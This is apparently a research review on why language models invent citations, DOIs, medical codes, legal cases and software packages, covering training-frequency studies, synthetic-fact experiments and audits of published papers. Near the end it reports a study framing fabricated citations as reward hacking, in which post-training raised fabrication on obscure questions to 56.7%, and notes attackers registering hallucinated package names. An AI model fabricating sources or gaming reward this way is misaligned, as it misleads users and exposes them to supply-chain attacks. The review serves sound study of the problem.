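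Some of the invented names come from a tendency to write lists of a typical length. Papers with a single author were given 2.5 names on average, 2.3 of them wrong. Even when GPT-4o got at least one author right, it missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that many citation styles shorten long lists to the first few names, so the tenth author appears beside the title less often than the first.

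Because the prompt didn't let models abstain, an error of 0.98 means only that forced guesses about obscure papers are almost always wrong. If models could abstain, they might do so most often on those papers, and fabrication could then be most common for moderately cited papers that the model has partly memorized. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave the measurement to future work.

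### How well citations track training text

Zhong and colleagues tested the proxy on about 6,000 papers, and the results support it less evenly than their overall conclusion suggests. In the raw search data, papers with at most two citations averaged by far the most Google hits because of a few short titles, including "Is this tragic or comic", which returned 49.3 million hits for a paper that nobody had cited. After they removed the top fifth of each group, the average rose from about 3 hits in the lowest group to 282 in the highest, but it stayed near 3 up to 128 citations, the range that contains nearly all papers.

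For the second check, Zhong and colleagues searched two open training corpora for each paper's title together with its first author. The average number of matches rose with citations, but a few papers accounted for most of the matches. The median was zero in every group except the most cited, where it was 4.5 in one corpus and still zero in the other. It's unlikely that a corpus of trillions of words never mentions so many papers with over 2,000 citations each. The search probably missed mentions because it required an exact match. When they capitalised each word of the titles, the average for the most cited group fell from 661 to 18.

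These checks make it plausible that a paper with 5,000 citations appears far more often in training data than one with 50, but they provide almost no evidence that a paper with 50 appears more often than one with 5. The relationship may also vary by field. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's error and citations was −0.48 in computer science but only −0.23 in materials science. Zhong and colleagues suspect that paywalls and hard-to-parse PDFs keep much of the materials science literature out of training data.

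### Recognising authors that a model can't name

A wrong author list could mean that the model never stored the names, or that it stored them and couldn't retrieve them. To find out which, Zhong and colleagues turned the task into a multiple-choice test for GPT-4o. Each question offered the true author list and three lists of the same length, made of random names from the same field. Guessing would get 25% right, so they rescaled the scores:

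corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o chose correctly about 84% of the time, a corrected accuracy of 79%. When it had to produce the names itself, its score (one minus the error) was below 1%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from poor retrieval of stored knowledge.

A model could also pick the true authors without having stored anything about the paper, by associating names with topics or with each other. A paper's true authors usually work on the same disease or in the same country, while three people drawn at random from a field as large as "medicine" rarely do.

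Zhong and colleagues therefore made the wrong answers harder. In one version, each wrong list was the true list with a single name replaced by another from the same field. Corrected accuracy for the least cited papers barely changed, from 79% to 78%. This sounds like strong evidence of stored knowledge, but the design may give the answer away. Suppose the true authors are Adams, Baker and Clark, and the options are:

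- Adams, Baker, Clark
- Dixon, Baker, Clark
- Adams, Evans, Clark
- Adams, Baker, Foster

Dixon, Evans and Foster each appear only once. Only the true list has no name unique to it, so someone who had never heard of the paper could identify it. The clue disappears if all three wrong lists replace the same author. Zhong and colleagues write that they replaced a randomly chosen author but don't specify whether the position varied within a question, so it is unclear how many questions have this problem. The clue would explain why GPT-4o scored less than one point lower on a supposedly harder test.

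In the hardest version, the replacement was someone who had written other papers with the first author. Corrected accuracy for the least cited papers fell to 53% (about 65% of answers correct). The same clue may still affect these results, but only for papers with three or more authors. A model could also answer correctly by associating one of several collaborators with the paper's topic. The 53% is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of how often GPT-4o has stored an obscure paper's authors. Running the same questions without the titles would show how much of the score comes from the lists alone.

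The results for DeepSeek-R1 also count against retrieval failure as the main explanation for errors on obscure papers. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, and reasoning helped models recover many Wikipedia facts in the experiments by Calderon and colleagues. But DeepSeek-R1's error on papers with at most two citations was above 0.98. Retrieval failure is a more convincing explanation for well-cited papers. On papers with 129–256 citations, GPT-4o scored 79% on the hardest test but only 7.5% when it had to write the names.

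### Medical codes: an apparent exception

One recent study, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the link between rarity and error. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts, to phrases in 68 hospital discharge summaries. When the prompt supplied the phrases and asked only for the codes, with no option to abstain, 14–19% of the codes the models gave didn't exist in the current US edition.

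The study estimated how common each concept is by using commercial software to count its occurrences in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its share of invented codes was −0.04, which is statistically significant, but frequency accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in that share.

The count probably isn't a good measure of pretraining frequency. Hospital records are confidential, so models are unlikely to have been trained on many of them. More importantly, doctors' summaries name a condition or test but rarely give its SNOMED CT code, so a concept can be common in hospitals while its code is rare in training text. The phrases with the most invented codes fit this pattern, since many are abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell), that appear constantly in clinical notes. GPT-5.2 sometimes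 answered with a correct code for MCV from LOINC, a separate catalogue for laboratory tests, which suggests that it had learned a code for the test but from the wrong system.

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, counted terms and codes separately. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of 18,988 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of clinical abnormalities, and 4,023 terms for parts of the cell from the Gene Ontology. They then searched PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers:

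| | Human Phenotype Ontology | Gene Ontology (cell parts) |
|---|---|---|
| Average mentions of a term | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average mentions of its code | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o's accuracy | 8.8% | 17.8% |

GPT-4o did half as well on the catalogue with more common terms but rarer codes. The two catalogues may differ in other ways, but models also did worse on rarer codes within each one. Measures of how often people use a code were among the best predictors of whether a model got it right. GPT-4o and Llama gave the correct code for only 0.3% of the Human Phenotype Ontology terms that nobody had used to describe a disease in the curated database. Codes starting with three zeros were easier, possibly because a model can guess part of the string from its format.

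Born and colleagues also measured a narrower outcome than fabrication as defined here. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a nonexistent code 14% of the time and the expected code 45% of the time. The other 41% were real codes for something else, although some were near misses, such as a slightly broader concept. The correlation of −0.04 excludes these real but wrong codes, which are also harder to catch. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and in most settings more than 99% of the nonexistent codes had the wrong one. A simple program could reject those codes, but it would accept a real code for the wrong condition.

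Pearson's correlation, which Born and colleagues used, may miss a relationship because it measures how well a straight line fits, and a few very common concepts can dominate it. Mallen and colleagues instead used the logarithm of popularity, and Zhong and colleagues used ranks. The SNOMED CT result is good evidence that how often a concept appears in hospital notes doesn't predict invented codes, but it doesn't show that the frequency of the code itself is irrelevant.

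### What the correlations leave open

Frequency usually varies together with other factors. A highly cited paper appears more often, but other writers also describe it in more ways, and its authors tend to be better known. A model that has learned only that a famous researcher works on a topic can sometimes guess the first author. The regression by Zhong and colleagues controls for the number of authors but not for their fame, so some of the apparent effect of a paper's frequency could come from the frequency of its authors' names.

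These studies also measure whether answers are right, and most gave models no explicit way to decline. They show that models are wrong more often about rare facts, but a model that gets them wrong when forced to answer could still decline reliably when allowed to. Whether rarity leads to fabrication depends on what the model does when it lacks the answer, which document counts don't measure.

The curves also can't show how many times a model must read a fact to learn it. If Kandpal and colleagues count ten documents for a question, three of them may state the answer, or none may. A paper with ten citations may appear in the training data dozens of times or never. Measuring how many readings a model needs requires training models on facts whose frequency the experimenter controls.

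## Training experiments: controlled exposure to facts

Kandpal and colleagues deleted 30% of a real corpus, which changed much more than the frequency of the facts they tested. Most experimenters avoid this problem by inventing people. They give each person a random birth date, birthplace, university and employer, write short biographies, and choose how many to put in the training data. No other text mentions these people, and their details can't be inferred from anything else, so a model that reliably answers questions about them must have stored the answers. The basic results are from 2024 and early 2025, mostly from models that were small even then. Since late 2025, researchers have tested some of these results at larger scale.

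### How many exposures a fact needs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They call each statement of a fact in the training data an *exposure*, and they measure knowledge in bits. A birth city drawn at random from 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and a birth date drawn from 67,200 possible dates takes 16 bits. Each person's details total 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

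When models were trained on each fact 1,000 times, the best stored about two bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best stored about one bit per parameter. At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Later work summarised in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts capacity as high as 3.6 bits per parameter, but also estimates that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Whether a large model has enough capacity therefore depends on how many obscure facts it is expected to store.

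Allen-Zhu and Li also varied the wording, using three versions of the data. In the first, every exposure used freshly chosen sentences in a new order. In the second, each person had a single biography, repeated 1,000 times. In the third, another language model had rewritten each biography 40 times. Capacity was close to two bits per parameter in all three. In their earlier work, however, models trained on one fixed biography per person could reproduce it but answer almost no questions about the person. This could matter for identifiers such as DOIs, which may appear often in training data but always in the same surrounding text if many websites copy the same database record.

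How well a model learns a fact also depends on what else is in the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of "junk" text for every useful one, capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Capacity at 1,000 exposures with junk was still slightly lower than at 100 exposures without it. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", reduced the drop to a factor of 2. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that when invented biographies made up only a small share of the training text, longer training barely helped, and the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as that share shrank.

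Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested this dependence on a larger scale. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and inserted chosen passages up to 256 times. For the same number of insertions, the models memorised a passage better in the smaller corpus. So even if 100 exposures are enough in a small corpus, they may not be enough in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

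### What one exposure leaves behind

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learned individual facts. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its data and intermediate versions, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in identical wording or paraphrased each time. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to key phrases.

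The probability jumped after every exposure and then decayed. The remaining share of the gain fell by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in steps since the last exposure, so the model forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. Identical repetitions produced bigger jumps than paraphrases but faster forgetting, and the gains from both were similar by the end of the run. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. A model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from an exposure than one trained on 170 billion.

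If a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact before the next exposure, the probability it assigns to that fact can never build up. Chang and colleagues propose that models fail to learn rare facts for this reason, and they call the longest workable gap between exposures the *learnability threshold*. They estimated the threshold by extending the forgetting curve to zero, without observing it directly, and they warn that the true value may differ and probably varies between kinds of fact. Calderon and colleagues found that recent models encode popular and obscure Wikipedia facts at nearly equal rates, which suggests that even the obscure ones recur often enough to stay within this threshold, perhaps because so many sites copy Wikipedia.

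*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) examines a much larger set of single exposures in OLMo 2. It compares 4,832 documents that appeared exactly once in training with matched documents that were held out. A single exposure raised the log probability by an average of 0.0221 per token, and in 85% of pairs the model improved more on the document it was trained on than on the held-out one.

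That gain makes each token about 2% more probable. If it applied evenly to a ten-token identifier, the correct string would become about 25% more probable, which is too small an increase to matter if the string started at one in ten million. A single exposure can therefore have a statistically detectable effect even though the model still almost always writes the wrong identifier.

### The plateau before individual facts

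Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a 44-million-parameter model as it learned invented biographies. They tested each person with sentence patterns that the model had not seen used for that person, so reciting a memorised sentence wouldn't help. Learning went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each birthplace, university or employer was overall.
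2. Its performance then stayed flat, at the level of an ideal guesser who knows these overall frequencies and nothing about any individual.
3. It began to connect particular people with their details.

The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues argue that it occurs because errors in the answer don't lead to useful corrections at the name until attention carries information from the name to the place where the answer forms. To test this, they restarted training with attention patterns from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model showed no plateau.

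As the model learned about individuals in its training data, it also became confidently wrong about people who weren't in it. During the plateau, when asked where such a person was born, it spread its probability over 800 cities. Once it had learned about individuals, it concentrated its probability on particular wrong cities. This hardly affected accuracy, because both kinds of guess are nearly always wrong. But it made it harder for a user or a detector to recognize the model's ignorance from its probabilities, though not impossible, because the model was still less confident on average about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned.

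### Sharing exposures between common and rare people

Zucchet and colleagues also made some people appear more often in the training data than others. This shortened the plateau, because the model could develop its recall route on the people it saw often and then use it for everyone, but it slowed the later learning of people it saw rarely. When training was short or the population large, an uneven distribution left the model with more knowledge overall. Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally gave the best results.

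A small calculation illustrates what happens to the rare people once the plateau is over. Suppose the training data has room for 20,000 biographies of 1,000 people. An equal split gives each person 20. An uneven split could give 100 common people 110 each and 900 rare people 10 each. Assume that every exposure permanently multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.82 (a gain of 0.6 in log odds, chosen only for illustration), and that the model starts by guessing evenly among *k* possible values. After *n* exposures the odds of the right answer are

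e^(0.6*n*) / (*k* − 1)

The table uses the numbers of possible values from Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, plus a seven-digit code.

| Detail | Possible values | Chance of the right answer after 10 exposures | After 20 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 100 | 80% | Over 99% |
| Birth city | 200 | 67% | Over 99% |
| University | 300 | 57% | Over 99% |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 0.6% | 71% |
| Seven-digit code | 10,000,000 | 0.004% | 1.6% |

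With 110 exposures, the model retains every detail about the common people. For the rare people, it retains majors and usually universities, but not birth dates or codes. Such a model is likely to recognise a rare person's name, since it can often say what the person studied, but the birth date it gives will almost always be wrong.

The result depends on treating each detail as a single choice. If the year, month and day each gained 0.6 per exposure, the rare people's birth dates would be right 61% of the time, and the codes would be right even more often, because each digit has only ten possible values. Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements support the single-choice treatment in the table when a model is short of capacity. In their experiments, capacity was about two bits per parameter however they divided a value into parts, so a long random code always took more capacity to store than a major.

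The calculation also ignores interference between facts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that continued training existing models on text about pairs of people, varying how often each person appeared with a given institution. In one condition, one association appeared 14 times as often as the other. The people, the number of sentences about each and the test questions stayed the same throughout. The more uneven the exposure, the more the models favoured the person with the stronger association, even when other facts in the prompt ruled that person out. The experiment provides causal evidence, which Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists did not, but the paper cautions that continued training does not reproduce how the models originally learned.

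### Changing the share of facts seen once

The singleton bound concerns a whole collection of facts, so testing it requires control over the share that appears exactly once. Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled this share in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* using bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training example was a film record with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They drew 10,000 records at a time from distributions in which either a few records were very common or nearly all were rare. They then had the model generate 10,000 new records and counted those that matched no real film.

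As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of fabricated records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. At a singleton rate of 100%, a fabrication rate of 50% satisfies the bound only if miscalibration is at least about 50%. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, so the results agree with the bound, but using the singleton rate alone as an estimate of fabrication would have given a figure about twice too high. When they tried to turn the bound into an equation, the coefficients changed with the model and the data, and they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect.

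The trend could also arise because the model mixes up films within the sample. With the sample size fixed at 10,000, more singletons also means more distinct films and fewer repetitions of each. A bigram model can't store a record as a unit, so if an actor appears in two films, it can begin with one film and finish with the other's director. More distinct films give it more chances to do this, which could increase fabrication even if the model never guesses at films missing from the sample.

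Miao and Kearns's experiments with transformers have the same difficulty. They fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset) two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, both old models, on 10,000 biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and fabricated less when there were fewer singletons, as the theory predicts, but they also had fewer people to learn about.

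#### What repeating some examples does

According to the theory, a model can fabricate less by becoming less calibrated. Miao and Kearns tried to produce this effect by repeating some of the training data. On data with a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained the small T5 model normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times each. Miscalibration rose, and the share of freely generated biographies with false details fell by about 40%.

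The intervention helps less with answering questions than the figure suggests. When a model is free to write any biography, it can make fewer errors by writing more often about the people repeated in its training data, even if it has learned nothing more about the others. On questions about named people, the error rate stayed near its level before the intervention, while ordinary training would have continued to lower it. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become fixated on the repeated examples.

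The timing of repetition also mattered. Late repetition helped T5 but made GPT-2 fabricate more. Early repetition reduced GPT-2's fabrication by 8–10% but made no lasting difference to T5's. Repetition at both stages had little effect on either model. Most current assistants share GPT-2's basic design, in which a single stack of layers predicts the next token, so the 8–10% figure is more relevant to them.

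In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, then tested them on results published after the models' original training data ended. A higher singleton rate led to more correct proposals. They report that the diversity of the training set couldn't explain this, which weakens the objection about distinct films, although their test concerned discoveries, while Miao and Kearns measured fabrications.

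Their theory replaces one of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions by treating some unseen statements as more plausible than others, with a chance of being true between α and β. Among these plausible statements, the ratio of discoveries (true unseen statements) to falsehoods must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each has an even chance of being true, a model makes one discovery per falsehood. A random DOI suffix has almost no chance of being correct, so a model that generates DOIs outside its training data produces falsehoods and almost no discoveries.

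### Fine-tuning on new facts

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant partly by fine-tuning it on example answers. Those answers may contain facts that the model doesn't know, and AI researchers had long suspected that such examples teach a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model of that period. They asked it each question many times with different example prompts and sorted the facts into four groups:

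- **Highly known:** its top answer was always right.
- **Maybe known:** its top answer was sometimes right.
- **Weakly known:** only its random samples were ever right.
- **Unknown:** it never gave the right answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when performance on separate questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm. With longer training it learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula described the results well:

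accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known examples learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown examples learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole dataset. When the model was trained on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on facts it had reliably recalled beforehand was 96% after a short run and 56% after a long one. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on its existing knowledge.

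Zucchet and colleagues offer a different explanation. When they fine-tuned their small model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network without attention showed the same behaviour, so new facts probably overwrite old ones in the MLP layers. A third possibility is leakage, where newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, as in work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). All three would lower accuracy on old facts. Gekhman and colleagues, who tested only one model, measured hallucination by accuracy, so their results don't show whether the model had learned to guess or had forgotten the old facts.

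Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) isolated the habit of guessing more cleanly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D, arranging the data so that the right answer to questions unfamiliar to the model was always B or C. The model still answered familiar test questions correctly, but as questions became less familiar, its answers moved towards an even split between B and C. It had learned the best blind guess for questions it couldn't answer and applied it to new ones.

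The same mechanism can also make a model abstain. When Kang and colleagues labelled the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often on less familiar test questions. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, it abstained at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar. Gekhman and colleagues found that relabelling unknown facts as "I don't know" also prevented the damage from long training. With the new labels, the model answered 36% of all questions correctly, down from 43%, and 22% wrongly, down from 57%.

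Kang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. They gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, which makes an answer worthwhile only if it has at least a 60% chance of being right, the model increasingly abstained. The experiments show in training, though with only one small model, that grading can encourage guessing, as Kalai and colleagues later predicted.

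Results in *It's All Training* (2026) suggest that abstention doesn't need a separate training stage. The paper describes models trained from scratch on synthetic text built from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A version with 13 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active at a time, abstained on 67% of entities outside those articles, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. This figure covers whole entities that the model has no reason to recognise, so it doesn't show what the model does when it knows a person but not their birth date.

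### From small models to frontier models

Even the largest Hubble training set, at 500 billion tokens, is a thirtieth of the 15 trillion used for Llama 3, which is itself an older model. Memorisation depends on how common a text is relative to the rest of the training data, so nobody can convert an exposure count from these experiments into an equivalent count for a frontier model whose training data is secret.

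Invented biographies also lack features that make real details easier or harder to learn. Most attributes in these biographies are independent of each other, while a real researcher's field, country and co-authors are related, so a model can use one to guess another. In the biographies used by Zucchet and colleagues, every sentence gives the person's name before the detail the model must learn, but a real page may give a paper's DOI in a footnote far from the title.

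Small models mostly have to answer immediately, while frontier models can think first. Thinking first helped recent models recall Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests, so a fact that a small model fails to recall after ten exposures might be recoverable in a large one. Frontier models also go through extensive training after pretraining, which may change whether they state a partly learned detail or withhold it.

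A developer could measure this by inserting invented papers into a real pretraining run, each with a random DOI and a set number of exposures. The developer would then ask the finished assistant for the DOIs, while allowing it to abstain. Wei and colleagues have done part of this experiment by inserting biographies that include long random identification codes at known frequencies, but they only pretrained their models and did not train them when to decline.

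## Models in use: invented citations, cases and packages

In everyday use, people choose their own prompts and can delete a suspicious reference before anyone else sees it. Published papers therefore contain only the fabrications that their authors missed. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many there are by examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN.

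### Non-existent references in papers

Their check looks only at titles and has three steps:

1. A program extracted each title and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed items that were probably not academic references and cleaned up titles that the program had extracted badly. A second search left 1.54% unmatched.
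3. The researchers looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a matching record, or if several papers cited a work with that title.

Some of the references that fail all three steps are real, so Zhao and colleagues don't call any single one fabricated. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. They treat that level as the ordinary rate of typos and database gaps, and attribute the excess since then to language models. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

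The rates are more reliable than the total, because nearly two thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a 10% sample and appear to have scaled up the result. A title search also can't detect a real paper listed with the wrong authors or DOI, so the number of references with an invented detail is probably higher than the count.

The link to language models is indirect but fairly strong. Across arXiv subfields, the excess correlates with signs of AI-assisted writing in abstracts (r = 0.44), and the same relationship holds for individual papers. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had begun using AI search tools and research assistants that collect references automatically by then. If so, access to the web has not stopped language models from inventing references.

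Most affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1. Authors therefore seem to accept a few bad suggestions among many good ones. Reviewers rarely catch them. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions, 85% of the hallucinated references remained.

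An invented reference becomes harder to detect once other papers copy it. Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that exist only in other papers' bibliographies, and the third step of the audit would accept some of them. Copying also makes the reference more common in future training data, so a later model could recall it as reliably as a real one.

### Who gets the credit

For arXiv papers, Zhao and colleagues also tried to match the cited author names to real researchers. They accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's work. Names in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than usual to match a real researcher. The researchers who did match had published 69% more papers and received 58% more citations than authors named in real references from the same month and field.

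This pattern would arise if a model filled in author lists with names its training text associates with the topic, because prolific researchers appear in that text most often. The valid references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, and Zhao and colleagues infer that models favour well-known scholars even when they cite correctly. But the models' users may also contribute to this bias. Last authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, and newcomers to a field may cite its best-known names whether or not they use a model.

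### What models write when asked for references

An audit of published papers can't show how often models fabricate references, because it doesn't count the suggestions that authors rejected. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references directly from ten models, mostly small or mid-tier, in four academic fields. The share of references that failed a database check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

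These rates depend heavily on how the check works. It gives each reference up to 100 points:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

A reference that scores 80 points or more counts as real. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. If a model gives the right authors and year but only the first six words of a ten-word title, the similarity is 0.6 and the score is 76. The reference then counts as hallucinated, even though a reader could trace it. When Naser lowered the threshold to 65, the range fell to 9.3–23.8%.

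It is unclear which threshold is more accurate. A model with web search classified 71 of 75 references in the 65–79 band as real, which favours the lower threshold. But *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, which scores references similarly, reports that human checkers found 16 of 35 near matches to be fabricated and only 4 to be clearly real.

Both scoring systems also handle poorly the errors that matter most here. Naser's formula gives exactly 80 points to a reference with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors, and counts it as real. The other study would score the same reference 0.80 if the venue were right, just short of the 0.85 it requires, and label it "unresolved". Neither formula includes the DOI, so a reference that is correct except for an invented DOI would normally pass both.

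Fabricated citations take a few recurring forms. Besides the recombined author lists mentioned earlier, *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* describes titles that closely paraphrase real ones, well-formed DOIs that don't work, and real journals or conferences paired with papers they never published. Each field looks right by itself, even when the combination matches no real publication.

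#### Recent papers and thinly covered fields

Neither study counted how often papers appear in training data, but some of their comparisons are relevant to rarity. When Naser asked for recent papers, 74% of the references failed the check, compared with 55% for foundational ones, and every model did worse on recent papers. (The overall rate for the ten models was only 42%, apparently because it includes prompts that supplied a list of papers to choose from.) The failure rate also varied by field, from 27% in language processing and AI, where work is published openly and preprints and blog posts are plentiful online, to 50% in structural engineering, where much of the literature is behind paywalls.

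*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* found a steeper drop when the prompt required recent papers, typically from the last five years. The share of references confirmed as real fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Almost all of the references still had dates in the required range, so the models followed the date instruction whether or not the papers existed. The four models tested are older ones, and even the best result, from Claude Sonnet, had only 47.5% of references confirmed as real.

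Recency is an imperfect measure of rarity because some of the requested papers were published after the models' training data ended and so were absent from it. The effect is still consistent with the results of Zhong and colleagues, who chose the papers themselves. When the prompt doesn't specify which papers to cite, models tend to cite well-known ones. In Naser's audit, the real papers they cited had median citation counts between 359 and about 1,130, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100. A user who asks for "important papers" will therefore see fewer fabrications than one who needs references on a narrow point.

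References that a model repeats across runs are more likely to be real. Of the references that appeared in only one of three runs of a prompt, 29% matched a real paper, compared with 89% of those that appeared in two or more. Guessing among many possibilities should produce this pattern. The percentages may overstate how well repetition identifies real references, though, because a model that copies from a supplied list of real papers will also repeat itself.

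### Court cases and software packages

Lawyers have submitted court filings that cite invented cases, and obscurity seems to matter there too. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models of the time about randomly chosen US federal cases. The models hallucinated least about Supreme Court cases and most about district court cases, which other courts and commentators discuss far less.

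Letting a model search a case database reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites tests in which commercial legal research tools with this ability hallucinated 17–33% of the time. That figure includes false statements about real cases, so it doesn't show how often the tools invented cases.

Checks on legal citations can also easily miss errors, because a search for the name of a case may confirm that the case exists without confirming its volume and page, which are the rarer details. In Naboulsi's own experiments, an AI judge with web search needed only one lookup for nearly half of the legal citations it examined, and it classified 90% of those as real. Naboulsi warns that the judge may have missed wrong volume and page numbers this way.

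Models make the same error in code when they import packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The invented names are a security risk because an attacker can register a package under one of them and wait for someone to install it.

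Checking whether a model repeats its answer should catch invented DOIs more reliably than invented package names. The digits of a DOI are close to random, so guesses at them should vary between attempts. A package name usually describes what the package does, so the task can suggest a particular wrong name. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had led to invented packages, 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten attempts, so a filter that accepts any repeated name would let them through.

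Rarity is also harder to define for packages. An invented name has no training frequency, and there may be no real package that does what the programmer needed. The relevant measure may be how much code for similar tasks the model has seen, which is hard to count.

### Training and prompts as separate causes

If rarity were the only cause of fabrication, two models with the same knowledge would fabricate equally often, and so would one model given two prompts that call for the same knowledge. Naboulsi tested both predictions on open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data.

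The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic literature and medicine, with 100 questions in each of three categories per subject:

- **Known:** the requested work is real and widely cited.
- **Obscure:** it is real, but other works have cited it only 2 to 49 times.
- **Unanswerable:** no such work exists.

The hypothesis was that fabricated citations are a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. If training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, an invented citation receives the same reward as a real one.

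#### Before and after post-training

The first experiment followed three model families through four stages: the pretrained base model, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation, and the final release. A response counted as a fabrication if it contained at least one fabricated citation. On obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones.

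The base models fabricated few citations partly because they rarely cited anything. Only 5% of responses from the base version of OLMo 2 contained any citation, compared with 76% from its final version. Post-training made the models cite much more often without making them much better at citing correctly.

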